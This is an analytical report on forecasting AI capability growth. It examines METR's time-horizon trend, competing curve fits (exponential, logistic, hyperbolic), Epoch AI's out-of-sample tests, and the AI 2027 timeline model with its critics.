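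*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested how these errors affect the trend. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Adding the uncertainty back widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

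Because the vertical axis is logarithmic, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, so is every horizon, and correcting the error lowers the line. The forecast date for reaching a given horizon then moves later by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. Even a tenfold error would delay the date by only a year.

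Errors that change with task length can bias the slope. If the people timed on hard tasks were more skilled than those timed on easy ones, METR's figures for the long tasks are too low, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks would make the slope too steep.

### What "acceleration" means on each scale

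METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, checked this by fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty, using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The assumption held fairly well at most lengths, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

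The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line assumption did, by all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

A flat stretch like this can produce an apparent acceleration. Suppose an AI's ability rises steadily, normally fast enough to double its horizon every six months, but between 2 and 32 minutes each doubling of task length adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. The horizon then goes from 2 to 32 minutes in six months instead of two years before returning to its old pace, even though the AI improves at the same rate throughout.

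METR's published chart largely avoids this distortion because its horizons closely track the ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI. These scores have no natural unit. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, and closer to each other than either was to the improved horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. METR's straight line is good evidence that ability on these tasks has risen steadily, but the minutes on its axis are less trustworthy, at least in the middle of the range.

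The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built with the method of Ho and colleagues, gives ability scores of this kind, in units that mean little to most people. Progress that looks linear on the ECI looks exponential in METR's hours, and both charts can be right. In both methods, success depends on the gap between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. If a task's difficulty rises by one unit each time the time humans need for it doubles, each additional unit of ability doubles the horizon.

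The table shows one imaginary series of models on three scales, using METR's formula with β = 1.

| Model | 50% horizon | Ability, in units since the first model | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 33% |
| C | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 67% |
| E | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| F | 32 hours | 5 | 89% |

If the models appear at equal intervals, progress accelerates when measured in hours, is constant in ability, and eventually slows in success rate. Nothing in the data makes any one of these columns the true measure of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that to call AI progress exponential, or to say that it has hit a wall, we need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and that AI capability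 has no such scale.

A claim of acceleration should therefore state its scale. When hours are plotted on a linear axis, a constant doubling time already produces an upward bend, so the bend adds no information if the doubling time is known. A shortening doubling time is a stronger claim, and it would also appear as a steeper line on the ECI if the relation between the two scales stayed the same. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this relation is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than today's, where difficulty might again rise unusually slowly or quickly. A bend in the horizon chart could then come from the tasks. It might still matter to an employer who pays by the hour, but it would be weak evidence that AI research itself had sped up.

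### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, and the people METR timed were new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. Its follow-up studies found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and much lower success rates when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the same complaint about the March 2025 paper. In that paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks.

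The November 2026 update gave further evidence of this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The day after that update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark horizons are wildly misleading about real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply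 internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a model's ECI score into a METR horizon, so it is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement. It is also well above 16 hours, where METR's warning begins. In METR's own data, Opus 4.6, released in February, has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The best 80% horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 26.7 hours by September, far faster than any trend METR has reported, so some of the gap probably comes from the conversion.

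The larger ratios also compare the best AI models available anywhere with those that OpenAI and Google use internally. The ratios of 33 and 41 do not have this mismatch, and they are only about a quarter as large.

The choice of 80% widens the gap further. METR's 80% horizons depend heavily on the fitted slope, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes them in its subtitle as an order of magnitude off. Naam also discusses the objection that ordinary work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the earlier example of a model with a two-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5. With Opus 4.6's shallower slope, it would cut the horizon about tenfold. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect AI can't reach 80% at any task length. A comparison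 at 50% would be much less sensitive to impossible requests.

The human times may also differ. METR's contractors start without context, so they probably take longer than someone familiar with the work would. If the companies' figures are based on staff who know the code, the same job counts as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR.

These differences could explain much of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Naam concludes that AI manages much shorter tasks in messy work than on benchmarks, which agrees with METR's own findings. The data count more against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over than against the benchmark trend itself.

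For forecasting, the growth of the internal horizon matters more than its present level. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the internal horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail METR's by about 18 months. Naam argues that the lag is getting longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But even at METR's pace, the horizon would have doubled only about once in those four months, so the record is too short to establish a different trend.

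## Exponential, logistic, hyperbola or broken line: choosing a curve for AI progress

Analysts have fitted METR's time horizons with a curve that levels off after mid-2026 and with others that reach infinity in 2026. The forecasts use largely the same measurements but differ in functional form and in how the analysts judged the fit.

Small differences in the data can lead to either forecast, as a general growth equation shows:

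growth rate = k(1 − cy)

Here y is the time horizon, and k and c are constants fitted to the data. The curve is a logistic with a ceiling at 1/c if c is positive, an exponential if c is zero, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date if c is negative. Suppose the best horizon was 40 minutes in one year and 80 minutes in the next. The third year's measurement then determines the rest of the curve:

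| Third measurement | What the fitted curve does next |
|---|---|
| 140 minutes | levels off at 320 minutes |
| 150 minutes | levels off at 640 minutes |
| 160 minutes | doubles every year for ever |
| 170 minutes | reaches infinity 2.5 years later |
| 180 minutes | reaches infinity 1.7 years later |

An error of about 12% in one measurement can change the best-fitting curve from an exponential to one that predicts a plateau or a singularity, and METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A longer series of measurements helps because their errors partly cancel, but only about 15 models set records between 2019 and the end of 2025.

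METR extrapolates an exponential, which its March 2025 paper found fitted the data for models released since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic partly because early data can't determine its ceiling. It also says the logistic fits poorly because growth shows no sign of slowing, but a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as closely as an exponential.

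### A plateau that had already begun

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. METR had reported that a logistic curve would put the inflection point, where the time horizon gains the most minutes per year, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

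This result depends heavily on the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a curve misses the points. METR minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so the early models hardly affect the fit, and a handful of models from 2025 determine where the curve bends. For example, a curve might predict 3 minutes for a model whose horizon is 3 seconds, and 130 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160 minutes. The second miss is about 100 times worse under Ge and colleagues' loss function, while the first is almost 400 times worse under METR's.

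Minimising squared errors in minutes suits data whose measurement errors are equally large for every model. METR's measurement errors grow roughly in proportion to the time horizon, which favours fitting the logarithm of the horizon instead. Sandberg and colleagues would also expect a logistic fitted to growth that has not yet slowed to have an inflection point close to the present.

Later measurements were well above this curve. A logistic levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about 4.6 hours. Raising that ceiling in line with GPT-5's higher estimate on METR's revised tasks gives about 7 hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That is above the ceiling,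 but the estimate's wide interval includes 7 hours, so this result alone did not rule the ceiling out. The horizon of about a working week that Faisal reported in November is stronger evidence, because a 7-hour ceiling could be consistent with it only if the change of tasks had an enormous effect.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which gives a reason for the plateau. It treats the base language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning as two technologies whose contributions multiply:

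h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

In this formula, h is the horizon, b is base capability and r is reasoning capability, which counts only for reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each capability contributes. In Ge and colleagues' preferred version, b and r each follow a logistic curve. They estimated that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress from larger models and more data was slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going, and the trend will slow as gains from reasoning do, unless another breakthrough takes over.

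The form of the model guarantees this plateau. Each logistic can at most double after its inflection point, so the horizon must grow less than fourfold after June 2026. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau without a breakthrough, and they leave people who know the field to judge how likely a breakthrough is.

The paper proves a theorem about a simplified version of its model, in which several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. At first every factor grows exponentially, and so does the product. As each factor nears its ceiling, its contribution to the growth rate approaches zero, until the product stops growing. The percentage growth rate in this version can only fall, so the theorem can't account for the speed-up in METR's horizons after 2024.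 The fitted model can, because it adds reasoning as a second technology only when the first reasoning models appear. Adding a third technology in the same way would restart growth.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in the horizon:

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | error in the horizon |
| Two-part model, logistic | 204 | probability of the observed task results |
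| METR's exponential | 340 | error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Two-part model, flexible curve | 512 | probability of the observed task results |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,875 | probability of the observed task results |

Only the single logistic was fitted to minimize the error measure used in this comparison. The two-part exponential model in the bottom row becomes an ordinary exponential when its reasoning term is set to zero, so it would fit at least as well as METR's curve if both were fitted with the same loss function. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting procedures as well as the shapes of the curves.

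Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two technologies multiply. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show how fragile the forecasts were. The title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much more definite, although the abstract keeps the disclaimer and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

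Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) ridicules the forecast by citing the next AI model released after the paper. That result counts against the single logistic but not against the two-part model, which agreed closely with METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. The November result is a better test of the two-part model, because its forecast should by then have been below METR's long-run trend. The best public AI model was at about twice that trend.

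### A hyperbola that won an unfair comparison

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum author fitted a hyperbola, H = C/(T − t)^q, to the same series. The author set the exponent q by hand and used a computer to estimate T, the date at which the horizon H becomes infinite.

| Exponent q | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
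| 2 | April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | July 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | October 2026 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | December 2026 | 11 December 2027 |

The author preferred exponents of 3 or less, assuming that an AI able to do month-long tasks would be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. The author took an infinite horizon to mean that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, which would not necessarily be superintelligence. The author thought this plausible in the very short term because the hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential. The total squared error was 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential.

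Another forum author read the code that the first had published and found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. Fitting an exponential to logarithms keeps its percentage errors small everywhere but still allows large errors in hours for the best models, and the scoring penalized the exponential for those errors.

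When the second author fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit their logarithms better. The first author accepted the correction and wrote in a notice on the post that the theoretical motivation still stood but had no experimental support so far.

Ge and colleagues' table has the same mismatch, because it scores METR's exponential in hours although METR fitted it to the logarithm of hours. Almost any flexible curve fitted directly to hours will look good by comparison, whether it levels off or goes to infinity.

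The original post's fits also suggested that the data did not favour an early singularity, because they kept improving as the exponent q rose to about 40. As q and T increase together, the hyperbola approaches an exponential. Each extra unit of q delayed the singularity by about half a year, so q = 40 would put it around 2047. The best-fitting hyperbola was therefore nearly an exponential, and the early dates came from the decision to keep q small.

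Three of the five dates have now passed. Four of the curves also required month-long horizons by October 2026, but METR's November figure for public models was about a working week.

The second author did not conclude that growth would stay exponential. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, looked almost identical to the exponential and fitted about equally well, but implied much faster growth. An S-curve with more parameters had a lower error and implied much slower growth.

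### Equal fits with different futures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted in 2026, avoids the mismatch by fitting a single statistical model to METR's task results and changing only the assumed path of AI ability over time. Four paths fitted about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets.

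| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

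Each range is calculated as if its curve were right. For the 125-year horizon, the average dates from the power law and the quadratic fall outside the straight line's 95% range. A range covering all three rising curves would run from July 2028 to October 2033, and one that also covered the saturating curve would have no upper end. The reanalysis warns that even the individual ranges are too narrow, because it treats the human completion times as exact.

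It also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The data left the prior for the singularity's date essentially unchanged, so METR's results contained almost no information about when one would occur, if one were coming.

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a test for growth whose acceleration is itself increasing, meaning that its third derivative is positive. On artificial data, the test detected 85% to 95% of the cases where such growth was present and gave false alarms in 5% to 15% of the others, depending on the noise. But an ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative, so the test can't show that growth is faster than exponential. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times, and had no suitable real data to try the test on.

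A METR researcher objected that the Bayesian reanalysis left out models from before 2024, and said that including them would probably favour a straight line or one that bends slightly upwards. When the reanalysis's author added the older models, the four curves still fitted almost equally well. But the longer record had a visible kink around mid-2024, which no smooth curve fitted well. The author had not tried a line with a break in it.

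### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and scored each curve on data not used to fit it. In the table, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of change it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | none |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | a jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
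| Broken line | straight, with a break if the data justify one | a new slope from a date chosen by the software |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady speed-up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | speed-up that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | speed-up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinity at t₀ |

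One of the four measures was the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, so a straight-line fit means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential fit means it grows double-exponentially. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI built the other two with a method similar to the ECI's, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

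None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch AI also constrained the smooth curves so they could not bend downwards. A slowdown could have appeared in the broken line or the reasoning split, but the study did not test the kind of plateau Ge and colleagues proposed.

Epoch AI tested the curves out of sample with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, forecast everything that came later, then added one more observation and repeated. The first windows ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated the forecast errors for the next observation and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as the main score in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever range favoured a particular curve.

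The choice of models could also have affected the result. If companies release models more often, progress may seem to speed up on a chart of record-breaking models even when it has not. Epoch AI therefore prepared each series in four ways: with only the record-breakers, with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the best score available on each day, and as a daily series that rises smoothly between records. Its main conclusions held for all four.

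Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across these three, separating reasoning models from the rest gave the best forecasts. The change in 2024 was both a jump in level and a break in slope, because reasoning models started out performing better and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.

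On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could have missed a real break in the trend.

To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series. Another curve stayed in the "best-performing" set if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this check as a rough guide to which curves are close rather than a formal statistical test. Several other curves that bend upwards also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

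The three positive results are not independent, because they cover many of the same AI models and all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Progress on such work may not have sped up in the same way. The maths index contains none of METR's tasks, however, so an oddity in METR's task set can't explain the whole break.

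The cause is also less certain than the name "reasoning split" suggests. Within the same few months, developers began using more computation when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced visible step-by-step reasoning, so Epoch AI can't separate the effects of the three changes.

### What a six-month test can settle

An out-of-sample test is much better evidence than a close fit to old data, because a curve with many parameters can follow the scatter in the points it was fitted to without predicting new ones any better. Epoch AI's results are good evidence that a forecaster in 2025 who fitted a single line to all the models since 2023 would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming over the next six months.

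The test has two weaknesses even at that range. Its windows overlap heavily, and the period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three separate half-years. The analysts also knew the history when they chose the curves, and they added a separate line for reasoning models because reasoning had turned out to matter. The first windows for METR's horizons and the ECI end before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody had the data to draw a second line at that point. The test therefore scored the parameters on unseen data, but not the decision to split the models.

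Beyond six months, the test provides much less information. The table below follows three imaginary curves that start today at the same level, each initially rising 10 points a year. One is a logistic at its midpoint, with a ceiling 50 points above today's level. Another is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10.

| Years from now | Logistic | Straight line | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
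| 1 | +9.9 | +10 | +11.1 |
| 5 | +38 | +50 | +100 |
| 9 | +47 | +90 | +900 |

After six months, the three curves differ by less than a third of a point, which ordinary scatter between models would hide. A hyperbola could predict best in a six-month test even if no singularity is coming, because it is steeper than a straight line and the true trend has recently steepened. If an exponential predicts best, there could still be a ceiling well above the present level. Repeating the test over longer ranges would help, but a five-year test needs five years of data after the fit, and reasoning models have existed for little more than two years.

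Epoch AI and the two-part model of Ge and colleagues give similar accounts of the recent past, in which reasoning arrived in 2024 and added to what base models could do. Epoch AI's best curve extends the steeper line, while Ge and colleagues' model bends it towards a ceiling. Measurements up to November favour the steeper line, but choosing between the two for 2030 depends on how far reasoning can improve and what comes after it.

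### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, suggests that forecasters who have no such understanding assume a trend will last about as long again as it has already. He calls this default Lindy's Law. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which gives about seven more years from 2026. Every exponential must end, but people often predict the end too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to do the same, but both trends continued.

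The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years, then:

chance that it ends within x years = x/(x + T)

With T = 7, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or the 22% that Astral Codex Ten gives. The median is seven more years, but the range around it is very wide. There is a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it continues for more than another 63 years.

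The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says the count should start at the trend's last change of shape, and Epoch AI's results put such a change in 2024. Counting from o1-preview in September 2024 to the essay in May 2026 gives 20 months instead of seven years, which raises the chance of another change within two years from 22% to 55%. The rule doesn't predict whether that change will speed up or slow down progress, and the one in 2024 sped it up.

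People also write about a trend when it has become striking, which may be close to its end, rather than at a random moment. Von Foerster's hyperbola had fitted about two thousand years of population estimates when he published it in 1960. The rule would have given it about a 0.5% chance of failing within a decade, but the population growth rate peaked in that decade. OpenAI's trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months covered more than five years of data and was probably already ending when OpenAI announced it. These cases are memorable because the trends broke, and Alexander's examples because the trends continued, so neither set shows how often the rule works.

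Alexander recommends the rule only to people who know nothing about the causes of a trend, and thinks understanding the process is better. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives such an explanation. It says that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year recently, and attributes the faster growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow much faster than the total budget.

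The November doubling time of 3.6 months still corresponds to tenfold growth a year. A line fitted across many months would be slow to reflect a recent change, so a slowdown may already have begun. But developers' spending can help test the proposed cause. If reinforcement learning already takes up a large share of compute and horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

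## The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027, speeds up its own development and surpasses the best humans at every mental task within about a year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered the story as their best guess and supported it with several research supplements. One supplement forecasts when AI will take over programming by extending METR's time horizons, partly along a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

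This forecast did not determine the story's date. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team finished the timeline model late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They therefore used the model mainly to explain their reasoning. When they began writing, 2027 was roughly the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication his median was later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median when the distribution of possible dates has a long late tail.

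### How the model reaches a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". Each copy of this AI would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing budget would be enough to run 30 copies for every research engineer it has.

The simpler of their two methods counts how many times METR's 80% time horizon must double before AI reaches that level. These are the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

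| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes (no range) | 15 minutes (no range) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month – 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours – 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get longer | 10% | 10% |
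| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5-fold (2.5–40) | 5.5-fold (2–20) |

A computer draws a value for each input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. METR's data informed the first two rows, while the others are largely judgement. Lifland thought real work at an AI company would require a horizon of about six months, but raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real ones of the same length.

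The lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, so Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's about 16. If doublings get shorter, each takes 10% less time than the last, and if they get longer, each takes 10% more. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the waits are:

| Growth | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings get shorter | 29 | 37 |
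| Doublings stay the same | 45 | 73 |
| Doublings get longer | 71 | 168 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than they release. The largest adjustment is for AI that helps with AI research. In Lifland's median case, algorithmic progress accelerates from 1.1 times its 2024 rate to 8.5 times. They attribute half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress ends up 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. This speed-up applies in all three rows, so even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

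Their preferred method instead starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. It then adds the time needed to close several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The forecasters also gave overall forecasts that allow for factors outside the models.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Median | 80% range |
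|---|---|---|
| Lifland, time-horizon method | August 2027 | October 2025 – 2039 |
| Lifland, RE-Bench method | December 2028 | December 2025 – after 2050 |
| Lifland, overall | 2030 | 2026 – after 2050 |
| Jurkovic, overall | 2028 | 2026 – 2040 |
| FutureSearch, overall | 2033 | 2027 – after 2050 |

Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the same supplement. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* discusses their later dates and warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

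### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before. The first n doublings then take

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)/r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds T/r. With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and a forecast that starts in April 2025 reaches infinity in January 2029.

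To get the horizon H at time t, solve this equation for n and put the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

H = H₀/(1 − rt/T)^q, with q = ln 2/(−ln(1 − r))

This is the hyperbola from the beginning of the report, and it reaches infinity at T/r. The choice of r determines the exponent q, which is about 6.6 for r = 0.1. The forum author in the previous section also set the exponent by hand.

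| Date | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| April 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| October 2028 | 161 hours | about 6,800 working years |
| January 2029 | 256 hours | infinite |

During the first year, the two curves could hardly be distinguished using METR's data. In February 2026 they were at 70 and 78 minutes, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 70 minutes. That supports a doubling time near 4.5 months, but the uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than the 8-minute gap between the curves.

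The date of infinity depends heavily on T and r. If r stays at 10%, the 80% range for T puts that date 25 to 90 months after the start. If T stays at 4.5 months, the date is 90 months after the start when r is 5%, 45 months when r is 10%, and 22.5 months when r is 20%.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The strongest objection was to the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, which the model gave a 40% to 45% probability with little justification.

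Lifland and Jurkovic argued that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do, and that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited METR's faster doubling time since 2024, but titotal replied that a recent speed-up could just as well be a temporary burst or the start of a faster exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic's argument that companies now release models sooner after training them counts against acceleration, because the shorter delay makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to remove it.

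The formula for the date when the horizon becomes infinite, T/r, does not include the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, a horizon of a nanosecond would therefore reach infinity on the same day as a horizon of 15 minutes. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings before Lifland's ten-year threshold, but only about eight months, compared with more than 13 years if every doubling took the same time. A Reddit user who tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual code, with all its types of growth, found that the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

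The simulations also left out some of the uncertainty by fixing the starting horizon at 15 minutes and r at 10%. Fixing r is the more serious problem because r determines how fast the curve approaches infinity, whereas an error of a factor of two in the starting horizon is only one doubling.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance, while Jurkovic had estimated that such assistance sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With the research speed-up included, the superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

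A different problem with the RE-Bench method was that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the scores but chose its ceiling themselves, at about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had almost reached it already. This is the familiar difficulty of finding a ceiling from early data. The choice of ceiling made no difference to the final dates, because the simulation did not use the fit. It used ranges that the forecasters had chosen with the fit in mind, and titotal thought the write-up had obscured this.

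titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with METR's data, without endorsing any of them:

| Curve | Reaches a 1.5-month horizon | Reaches a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual speed-up fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
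| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a 10-hour ceiling | never | never |

The top two curves have since failed. They required a horizon of about 250 working hours at 80% reliability by mid-2026, but the horizon reported in November was about 40 hours, and at only 50% reliability. This doesn't refute the whole model, which also included slower curves and a wide range for every date.

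### What the authors defended and what they corrected

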